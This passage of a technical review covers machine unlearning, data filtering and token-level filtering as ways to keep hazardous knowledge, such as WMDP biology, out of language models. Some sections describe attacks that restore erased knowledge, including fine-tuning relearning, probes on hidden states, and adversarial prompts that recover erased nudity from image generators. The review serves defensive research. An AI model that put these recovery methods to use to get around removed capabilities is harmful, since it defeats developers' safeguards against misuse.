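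Such a shallow change might come undone by chance, as fine-tuning jostles the weights. Kodama and colleagues tested this by comparing two directions. Call the difference between the erased and the original weights $d_0$ and the change during fine-tuning $d_f$. The share of the second change that lies along the first is

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

where $d_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of $d_f$ parallel to $d_0$. A random change to the weights of a four-variable clause would average about 0.42. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, so the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure. The fraction doesn't record in which direction along that line they moved, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved back. Kodama and colleagues suggest that clauses share features, so that practising one repairs features that another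 needs. They have yet to test this in larger models, where a fact has no such tidy pattern.

These accounts assume that an unlearned model still holds the knowledge, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tries to find it without fine-tuning the model at all. The paper starts with a proof that a model can keep information inside while its output reveals none. The last layer turns the hidden state, the model's final internal representation, into a score for every possible next token. If a change in the hidden state raises all the scores equally, the probabilities stay the same. More exactly, let $S$ be the sensitive content, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Then

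$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2 \, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average position of the hidden state along some direction for a given $S$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how unevenly the token scores respond to movement in that direction. Unlearning can bring $\varepsilon$ to zero and leave $\mu_S$ as it was. The output then reveals nothing about $S$ through that direction, while the hidden state still encodes it.

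The proof shows only that this can happen. To find out whether it does, the researchers trained a new output layer, or probe, on the hidden states at each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe was trained on 80% of the erased questions and tested on the remaining 20%. One question was about the year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes a few layers from the end produced 2005 in each case. On the WMDP biology questions used in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, RMU seemed to erase more than NPO when measured by the multiple-choice test, but the probes recovered considerably more from RMU. A probe may learn some of its answers from its own training questions, so a model that had never seen the material would be a useful baseline.

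The same researchers then trained models to defeat the probes. On a set of news articles, they briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on part of the forget set and measured how closely it continued the original articles. Their method scored 26.8, about 35% lower than the 41.3 for SAM, an earlier defence against relearning, although the researchers claim a 61% reduction. On TOFU, their method did no better after relearning than plain NPO. Models unlearned with two older methods scored 73.2 and 78.9 on the news articles, well above the original model's 56.3 before unlearning, so the fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text as well as reviving what they already had.

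### Erased concepts in image generators

Developers also use unlearning on text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture, to stop them from producing nudity or copying an artist's style. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tested how easily such concepts return. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers had erased a concept and trained a small add-on for each, using a few example images and variations that the model generated from them. The training took about 15 minutes. The share of the lost ability that came back is

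$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{after retraining} - \text{after unlearning}}{\text{before unlearning} - \text{after unlearning}}$$

where each term is how often a classifier finds the concept in the model's pictures. The table gives this share for five of the erasure methods. The last column shows the image quality of the models without nudity before retraining. It uses FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, on which the original model scored 17.

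| Erasure method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | FID after erasing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 81% | 72% | 49% | 18 |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 62% | 51% | 34 |
| EraseDiff | 7% | 52% | 51% | 17% | 233 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 18% | 8% | 19 |
| SH | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 129 |

Polowczyk and colleagues divide these results into short-term forgetting, which retraining on a few images reverses, and long-term forgetting, which resists such retraining. They suggest that in short-term forgetting the model keeps the visual features but loses their link to the word, as when ESD removes nudity. In long-term forgetting, unlearning has replaced the features themselves, and retraining has to build them again. The kind of forgetting depends on both the method and the concept. After unlearning with SalUn, parachutes came back easily and nudity hardly at all.

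A few pictures of parachutes could also teach a model what a parachute looks like, so recovery alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from an ESD model that was retrained only on images of nude men. It again produced nude women, with about as many detected features as the original model, and the images of men could not have taught it everything it recovered.

Long-term forgetting often came with serious damage to the model. EraseDiff and SH degraded image quality so badly that the models had lost much more than the target concept. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back, is more encouraging because its image quality stayed close to the original. Even so, adversarial prompts drew nudity from the AdvUnlearn model in 22% of cases before retraining and 62% after. "Long-term" here means that the forgetting is harder to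 reverse with a few images, not that the knowledge is gone.

### Distilling the unlearned model

If unlearning hides knowledge from a model's outputs but leaves it in the weights, one remedy is to train a new model, the student, on the outputs of the original, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) is based on this method, which is called distillation. A student that starts from random weights has no hidden knowledge of its own, and it learns from outputs that leave that knowledge out.

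Whether erased knowledge comes back depends heavily on the starting weights. The researchers trained an ordinary model, which already had the unwanted knowledge, to imitate one that had never encountered it. The second model was an ideal one to imitate, yet a few steps of fine-tuning still undid the unlearning. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student to imitate an unlearned model, the student learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability.

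Kodama and colleagues saw much the same in their small networks. They trained a student without examples of the target clause, and its weights were almost unrelated to the teacher's pattern for that clause (cosine distance of about 1). Fine-tuning on the other clauses never restored the erased one, and neither did 60 passes over data that mixed it with others. Training on the target clause alone restored it every time, in a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. Distillation therefore protected the networks much better against accidental recovery than against deliberate retraining on the target clause.

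Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes a compromise called UNDO. The developer applies ordinary unlearning, copies the resulting model, partly scrambles the copy's weights with random noise, and then trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. More noise makes the unlearning more durable because it destroys more of what the weights still hold, but the copy then needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

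At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the treatment took 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining. These results are from artificial language and arithmetic tasks, where the researchers could filter the data perfectly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP.

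Even with a saving of 20 to 40%, UNDO takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, whose main attraction is that it avoids anything like a second pretraining run. UNDO saves much more on labelling, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying the whole corpus. In a corpus of 550 billion tokens, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, 0.01% is about 55 million tokens. UNDO may therefore appeal most to a developer who already has a trained model and no reliable way to sort all of its training data.

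## Filtering the training data, and what it takes to close the gap

Unlearning is applied to a model that already knows the material. Data filtering avoids this by keeping most of it out of training, but the developer first has to find the material among hundreds of millions of documents, and every filter misses some. A filtered model also learns from all the related text left in the corpus, so it may need less help than expected to learn what was removed.

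### From keyword list to filtered corpus

O'Brien and colleagues describe in unusual detail how to build a filter. They started with 24,453 research papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of the target domain in biology. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and then to discard terms that were not relevant to the target domain on their own. They also removed terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, leaving 6,178 terms.

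Looking up words takes little compute, so the keyword list can run over the entire corpus. About 92% of documents contained at most one of the terms and stayed in without further checks. O'Brien and colleagues tried removing all of the other 8%, and separately tried passing them to a classifier. The classifier was a small language model that they had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text belongs to the target domain. The expert-labelled examples were all research papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam question, so the researchers added versions of the papers rewritten in those forms to the classifier's training data, along with real web pages.

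The developer still has to choose the probability above which a document is removed. O'Brien and colleagues set this threshold at about 0.01, so the filter removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than roughly a 1% chance of belonging to the target domain. In their main experiments, they used the classifier only for the last phase of pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens and has a larger share of academic text. It removed about 5% of documents in that phase, compared with 9% for the keyword list alone and 2% for the classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

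The last step is to replace the removed text. If the developer only deleted documents, the filtered model would train on less text, and on less science in particular, and nobody could tell whether a lower score came from the missing topic or from the reduced training. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text removed from the last phase with documents that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a little of the corpus for the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool for the same reason.

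Building and running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, even with the classifier in use throughout.

### What slips through

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of target documents that it catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that really belong to the target domain. Researchers often combine the two into a single score,

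$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which treats both mistakes as equally bad. For a safety filter they aren't. A document removed by mistake costs the model a little general knowledge, while a missed one teaches it what the developer wanted to keep out.

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision on test documents that included web pages. In a large corpus, even a filter with 98% recall can miss many documents. With the threshold at 0.5, the keyword list and classifier together picked out 0.94% of the 410 million documents in the main phase of pretraining, or about 3.9 million. If that is roughly the true number of target documents, a filter that misses 2% of them leaves nearly 80,000 in the corpus. This estimate is rough because the list may do better or worse on the open web than on the test documents.

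Glarou and Jaggi (2026) faced the same choice in *DETER*, where the target domain was medicine. The threshold with the best $F_1$ score would have left 15% of medical documents in their corpus. They instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of all tokens, which caught 99% of the medical documents. More than half of the documents they removed were not medical.

Even a filter that caught every targeted document would leave fragments in the others, like the stray phrases that taught GPT-2 some French. Rathi and Radford quote an English sentence in which a man declares, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile." A document filter could remove those six words only by discarding the whole page.

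Rathi and Radford also measured how labeling errors affect filtering. They randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels and trained a series of models on the resulting corpora. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more text. This worked for Rathi and Radford when the model was large enough to learn its other subjects from the remaining text, but it lowered performance in all areas.

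### What a third of the margin is worth

The drop from 33.7% to 30.8% that Chen and colleagues measured at Anthropic, a third of the margin over guessing, is easier to interpret with a simple model of how someone takes a multiple-choice test. Suppose that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. Its accuracy $a$ is then $k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

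This gives 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one, so filtering removed the answers to about four questions in every 100 and left the answers to about eight. The calculation is crude, because a model that can rule out one or two options does better than random guessing even when it can't identify the correct one.

This is weak evidence of protection. The unfiltered model barely knew the subject, so the experiment cannot show how much a filter would remove from a model that knew it well. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They tried a range of thresholds and report the 33% from one of them. If they chose that threshold after seeing the scores, the result will look somewhat better than it should. They did not test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, which they leave to future work.

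The experiment is better evidence that filtering need not harm a model's other abilities. At the chosen threshold, scores for prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, and filtering raised them at some thresholds and lowered them at others.

The paper also suggests that a classifier's score on synthetic documents may not predict how well it filters real ones. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones and compared six classification methods on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of what counts as harmful, scored highest, with an $F_1$ of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Since the large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, they used it only to check the documents the small one had flagged.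 This combined filter slightly raised WMDP accuracy instead of lowering it, and filtering with the small model alone worked better. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### A model that never learned the topic

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which has 6.9 billion weights, is a stronger baseline. It answers 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so filtering has more room to lower its score. The table compares it with two filtered models on the stricter versions of the test described earlier, one that leaves out questions with guessable answers and one that hides the list of options. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The last two columns show general knowledge. One gives the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and the other gives the average of four tests, including MMLU.

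| Filter | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with classifier in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the test showed the answer options, filtering removed between 42% and 50% of the models' margin over guessing. When the options were hidden, it removed at least 84%, and the model with the stricter filter did no better than chance. Part of the difference probably comes from knowledge of ordinary biology, which can rule out implausible options without identifying the right answer. If so, the version with hidden options better measures knowledge of the target domain itself.

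The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer exam questions in training. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had removed anything on the keyword list. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering seems to have left general knowledge intact, though the tests are too noisy to detect small losses. The paper reports the unfiltered model's score on LAMBADA, one of the four general tests, as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. When a single model's score varies that much, a change of one or two points in the average means little. The stricter filter did lower the MMLU score by 1.7 points, which may be a real loss.

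O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP makers' collection of papers. They went through the collection twice, which took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

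This is a demanding test because the collection includes papers used to write the WMDP questions, which makes it close to ideal training material for an attacker. But the keyword list came from the same collection, so the filter was also unusually well suited to the test. For a topic without such a collection, a developer would have to build the filter from a vaguer description, and it might miss more.

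O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good text, and point to the $200,000 spent on WMDP as a sign of what such data might cost. But that sum also paid for experts to write thousands of questions, which an attacker would not need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public archive of biomedical research. So the data for this stand-in was not hard to get, although text that is actually dangerous may be.

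They also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the collection of papers twice, once with subtle errors and once with glaring ones, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. This made little difference to the models' resistance to fine-tuning, and the false documents often raised scores on the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong biology gave the models enough exposure to the subject to use shortcuts in multiple-choice questions.

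### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a few words on an otherwise harmless page can teach a model something, as GPT-2's French suggests, the developer could remove those words and keep the page. Rathi and Radford did this for medicine in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text, where the model can use them as context, but the training program skips them when it adjusts the weights. Removal skips them too, and replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never receives the original token.

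Both need a label for every token, and nobody has a corpus labelled in such detail. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They picked 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

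The autoencoder was too slow to run over the whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to an infection or to computer security. It reached an $F_1$ score of 0.89.

To compare the two approaches, they trained models with 521 million weights on corpora from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology, the nearest subject to be retained. Token filtering therefore removed the same amount of medical knowledge while preserving more knowledge of biology.

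The difference was much larger in their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights. Document filtering produced a compute slowdown of only about 30-fold, compared with the 7,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier for token removal. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so computation grows with the square of the number of weights. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 330 million weights. That size is well within the range of models they trained, so the 30-fold figure is more reliable than the 7,000-fold one.

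Both slowdowns grew with model size, so by this measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale. The gap should shrink with scale if, as some claim, models will work out what is missing.

Tests with actual questions show effects in the same direction as these results, though not of the same size. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering left the model weaker than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU. When Rathi and Radford had the models answer medical questions in their own words, a judge model rated answers from the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as those from the unfiltered model. Some of the token-filtered models' answers were circular, such as one explaining that a red eye can be caused by factors such as a red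 eye, and others were fluent but wrong.

Filtering also made the largest models slower to catch up when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on medical papers. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearning method RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and removal 13 times as many. Document filtering's 1.5-fold advantage is modest compared with the more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues found.

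### Suppressing the topic while the model learns

The documents that a filter removes usually go to waste. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, used some of them as negative examples. Their models train on the filtered corpus as usual, but after every 50 steps the training program takes one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, an ordinary step changes the weights $\theta$ by

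$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \ell_{\text{kept}}(\theta)$$

and a suppression step by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c \, \eta \, \nabla \ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on each kind of text, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of suppression, which was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

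Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of PubMed papers each model needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting such papers. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
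| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest model with only a document filter caught up after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, or two or three steps of 40,960 tokens each. With suppression, it took about 51 steps, or 20 times as many tokens.

Suppression was much more effective during pretraining than after it. In the model with 521 million weights, gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining increased the number of tokens needed by only 6% over filtering alone, while doing it during pretraining increased the number more than 13-fold. The side effects were fairly small. In the largest model, the loss on general text ended up 0.01 above that of the unfiltered model, and the loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

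A high loss before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how long the effect would last. The program that adjusts the weights keeps a running record of past adjustments, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for learning and for suppression. When they used a single record in their smallest model, the loss on medical papers rose by about 11 instead of 0.5. Yet the model needed no more fine-tuning to catch up than it did with separate records, and nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps.

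A longer recovery also doesn't show that the suppressed model contains less medical knowledge than the filtered one. Both were trained on the same filtered corpus, but the suppressed model was then trained against medical text, which may have left its weights in a state that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the two models differ in what knowledge they contain or in how they store it. Restoring the knowledge takes the same effort whichever explanation is right, but only a lack of knowledge would protect against a cleverer method of fine-tuning.

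### Why 0.1 million tokens in one study and 300 million in another

Glarou and Jaggi undid a document filter with 0.10 million tokens, about one three-thousandth of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used without undoing theirs. At first glance, filtering looks almost useless from the first result and like the best safeguard available from the second.

Much of the difference seems to come from what the researchers counted as catching up. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted the text of medical papers. By that measure, Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model was never far behind the unfiltered one. Its loss was only 0.21 higher, which means it gave each correct token, on average, about a fifth less probability. Most words in a medical paper are ordinary English or set phrases of scientific writing rather than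 medical knowledge, and a model can learn those phrases from a handful of papers.

Glarou and Jaggi's figures support this explanation. They measured how improbable each model found the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, this loss was 1.37 higher in the filtered model with 521 million weights than in the unfiltered one. When fine-tuning had brought the filtered model level at predicting medical papers, its loss on the questions was still 1.54 higher.

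The unfiltered model is also easy to match, because it was trained on educational web pages without extra training on PubMed papers. The same three steps of fine-tuning would presumably have improved its predictions too. A fairer comparison would fine-tune both models on the same text, as Deeb and Roger recommend for unlearning, and see whether any gap remains.

The domains also differ. If 45% of what Glarou and Jaggi removed was medical, medical text made up roughly a tenth of their corpus. It also overlaps with biology, psychology and public health, which they did not count as medical. The domain O'Brien and colleagues targeted was perhaps a tenth of that size, and it consists largely of specific facts, which are harder for a model to learn from neighbouring subjects than the general vocabulary of illness.

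Filter quality explains less, since each filter caught 98% or 99% of the target documents, at least in the researchers' own tests. Model size matters in one respect, because larger models train on more text. Fine-tuning came to about 0.0005% of pretraining for Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model and 0.055% for O'Brien and colleagues', so the difference shrinks from a factor of 3,000 to a little over 100 when measured as a share of pretraining. But Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens in total than the smaller ones.

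The fine-tuning was not equally efficient. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that let each model catch up fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate for all their runs. They did tune their attacks, but they acknowledge that other attacks might work better. The two numbers also measure slightly different things, because 305 million is where O'Brien and colleagues stopped, while 0.10 million is the point at which the other model caught up.

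Nobody can say exactly how much each of these differences contributes until someone runs the same models through both tests. But an attacker wants answers, and Glarou and Jaggi's low figure is a poor guide to how hard those are to recover, because their filtered model had not recovered any. Their comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute numbers. It shows that a filter alone offers little resistance to learning the style of a field, and that suppression during pretraining offers considerably more. That advantage may depend on the domain, since they tested only medicine, and they trained each model only once.

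### Making room for mislabelled text

All of these methods depend on a classifier that labels, before training, what belongs to the target domain. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while the developer wants to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine. Those are mostly the same, but a passage may improve a skill without mentioning it, and even a more accurate classifier would miss that passage. Rathi and Radford also worry that filtering could stop improving with scale, because a capable enough model may learn a great deal from the few examples that the filter missed.

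In *Beyond data filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) leave the target documents in the corpus and try to control where in the model the knowledge ends up, a method known as knowledge localisation. The developer sets aside some of the weights for the target domain, and training on a document labelled as belonging to that domain adjusts only those weights. After pretraining, the developer deletes them, which should remove the knowledge.

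Localisation is attractive because it may contain what the model learns from documents that nobody labelled. When a filter misses a document, any of the model's weights can learn from it. With localisation, the reserved weights have already specialised in the subject by the time many of the missed documents appear in training, so in principle those weights contribute most to predicting the documents and absorb most of what the model learns from them. Rathi and Radford describe this as the model learning to do its own classification from weak labels.

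According to Glarou and Jaggi, Shilov and colleagues' localisation method withstands fine-tuning and can do better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. They also cite that work's finding that a filtered model's loss on the target domain drops quickly once even a few target documents get through, which is why they filtered so aggressively. Localisation is therefore most attractive where filtering works worst, such as in domains that have unclear boundaries or that few experts can label. Its advantage is less obvious where a developer can catch 99% of the target documents, and Glarou and Jaggi did not include it in their comparison.

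## Whether a model can work out what was left out

Even if a filter removed every document about a topic and every passing mention of it, the corpus would still cover related sciences, and a model might work out the missing content from those. A better classifier couldn't prevent this, because no single document would reveal the content.

### The argument from derivation

People who expect filtering to fail often argue that a model can infer a good deal about the dangerous cases from related knowledge, such as ordinary chemistry and standard laboratory methods. They add that people discovered every fact a filter now removes at a time when no text contained it, so a capable enough model should be able to do the same, with the help of everything learned since. On this view, a filter would only delay a model's access to the knowledge, and the delay would shrink with each generation of models.

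Defenders of filtering tend to grant that a model could in principle work out what was left out, but they reply that deriving something is far harder than remembering it. A model that has read a procedure many times can reproduce it almost automatically, while a model that has never seen any part of it has to invent each step and notice its own mistakes. In a hypothetical derivation of 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would get the whole derivation right only about 12% of the time, so it matters whether the model can check its work along the way.

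In mathematics, a model can work out results that were left out of its training data. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes systems at Google DeepMind that solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been unsolved for 56 years. The systems combined language models with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. If nobody had published solutions before, the models cannot have remembered them, so models can derive new results in at least some subjects. Biology has nothing like Lean. The people who first worked out how to grow a virus corrected their mistakes mainly through laboratory experiments, which a model that only has text cannot run. The fact that people once discovered something is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that a model could rediscover it, at least for content that came from experiments.

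The filtered models described earlier give some evidence that small models don't work out what was left out, since Rathi and Radford's gap on medical text widened as their models grew. But those models had under two billion weights, so the results don't show what a far more capable model would do.

### How a model identified Paris

The best-known experiment on this question comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), and it doesn't filter any data. *Connecting the Dots* studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered over its training data without seeing them in the prompt. The researchers chose a hidden value $z$ and fine-tuned a model on many documents that depend on $z$ but never state it. They then asked questions in a quite different form that only a model that had learned $z$ could answer well. The model had to answer without writing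 out any reasoning.

In the main example, $z$ was a city. The researchers gave Paris the label "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict its distance from known cities. One training example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. They did the same with São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using about 5,000 examples for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The distances contained random error, so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. The abstract describes the data as distances only, but the fuller account also mentions compass directions.

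The distances are enough to fix the city. If the unknown city $c$ has latitude $\varphi_c$ and longitude $\lambda_c$, its distance $d$ from a known city $k$ satisfies

$$\cos(d/R) = \sin\varphi_c \sin\varphi_k + \cos\varphi_c \cos\varphi_k \cos(\lambda_c - \lambda_k)$$

where $R$ is the radius of the Earth. A single distance only places $c$ somewhere on a circle. The circle around Sydney is not much help here, because Paris is about 16,960 km from Sydney and London about 16,990 km. New York separates them better, at 5,840 km from Paris and 5,570 km from London, and so does Nairobi, at 6,480 and 6,820 km. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance picks one of them. With thousands of examples, the random errors largely cancel.

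Nobody knows whether GPT-3.5 did anything resembling this calculation. But when the researchers asked which cities "City 50337" and the other four labels stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to get from city to country to cuisine. When offered typical foods from the right country and its neighbours, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. Treutlein and colleagues repeated the questions with the labels shuffled to rule out habits such as answering "Paris" to any question about a city, and the models did consistently worse.

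The misses are also unsurprising, because the models' predictions of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, and Paris is only about 340 km from London.

The model essentially failed to identify the city when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. It therefore seems to have identified the city during fine-tuning, not when questioned. The comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used many more examples and the model could not reason in writing about those in the prompt. However, increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

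### Where the inference broke down

The other four tasks were more abstract, and GPT-3.5's results were more mixed.

| Task | What the training data showed | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | The definition of each function | Right for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions, neither of them named | Which two of five functions were in use | Above the baseline but poor |
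| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a consistent lean the right way |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each one | 80% average probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how much evidence the models could pool. One question was whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, which a handful of flips cannot reveal. To get it right nine times in ten takes roughly

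$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.28\,(\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2})}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 121$$

flips, close to the 122 that Treutlein and colleagues calculated. No document contained anything like that many. Yet from the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to the two answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4.

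Combining two hidden values was much harder. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one unknown function after another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two such functions. In the mixture task, which gave the model no names to attach its conclusions to, it computed the functions almost perfectly but was often wrong about which ones they were.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues could afford to run on both. On three of them it was no better at the training task, so the improvement there came from better inference. This suggests that the ability grows as models become more capable, but two models with undisclosed differences aren't enough to establish a trend. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to be able to do this in cases that matter for safety, because those would require much more complex reasoning.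 They also noted that they had built tidy datasets for the purpose, whereas the clues in a real corpus lie among a great deal of irrelevant text.

*Limited Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reported less favourable results. It tested whether models could combine facts from training into new ones, and found them poor at it even when the facts were next to each other in the training data. Training on worked examples of the reasoning barely helped. The models seemed to fail because they had trouble retrieving the facts, especially those about how two things are related.

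*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) makes the successes look less like reasoning. It found that in many published cases, fine-tuning in effect added one constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushed it towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same behaviour. If something similar happened with the cities, training on the distances connected a new label to the extensive information GPT-3.5 already had about Paris, rather than producing that information from scratch.

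In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and later worked out, from sample replies, which chatbot had written them. It reasoned backwards from evidence to cause, but it had already learned about the cause in training.

This difference is crucial for filtering. A developer who filtered Paris out of the corpus would remove its name, its food and its link to France. A model could still learn from the distances that some place lies at 49 degrees north and 2 degrees east, and might infer that it is in France, but could hardly infer its name. The functions are a partial exception. Models correctly defined even functions such as $x + 883$, which had probably seldom appeared in their training data, by combining familiar parts in a new way. Models may be able to infer a hazardous method in the same way if it consists of familiar steps in an unfamiliar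 order. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the much more capable models of 2026, which can also reason in writing at length before answering.

### Models trained only on old text

A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before a certain year and check which later discoveries it can work out, since those discoveries are now on record. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting a current model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge, which remains hidden in the weights. Researchers therefore have to pretrain these models, often called vintage models, from scratch.

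*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest language models trained only on old text. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a smaller model trained on Classical Chinese books written before 1840.

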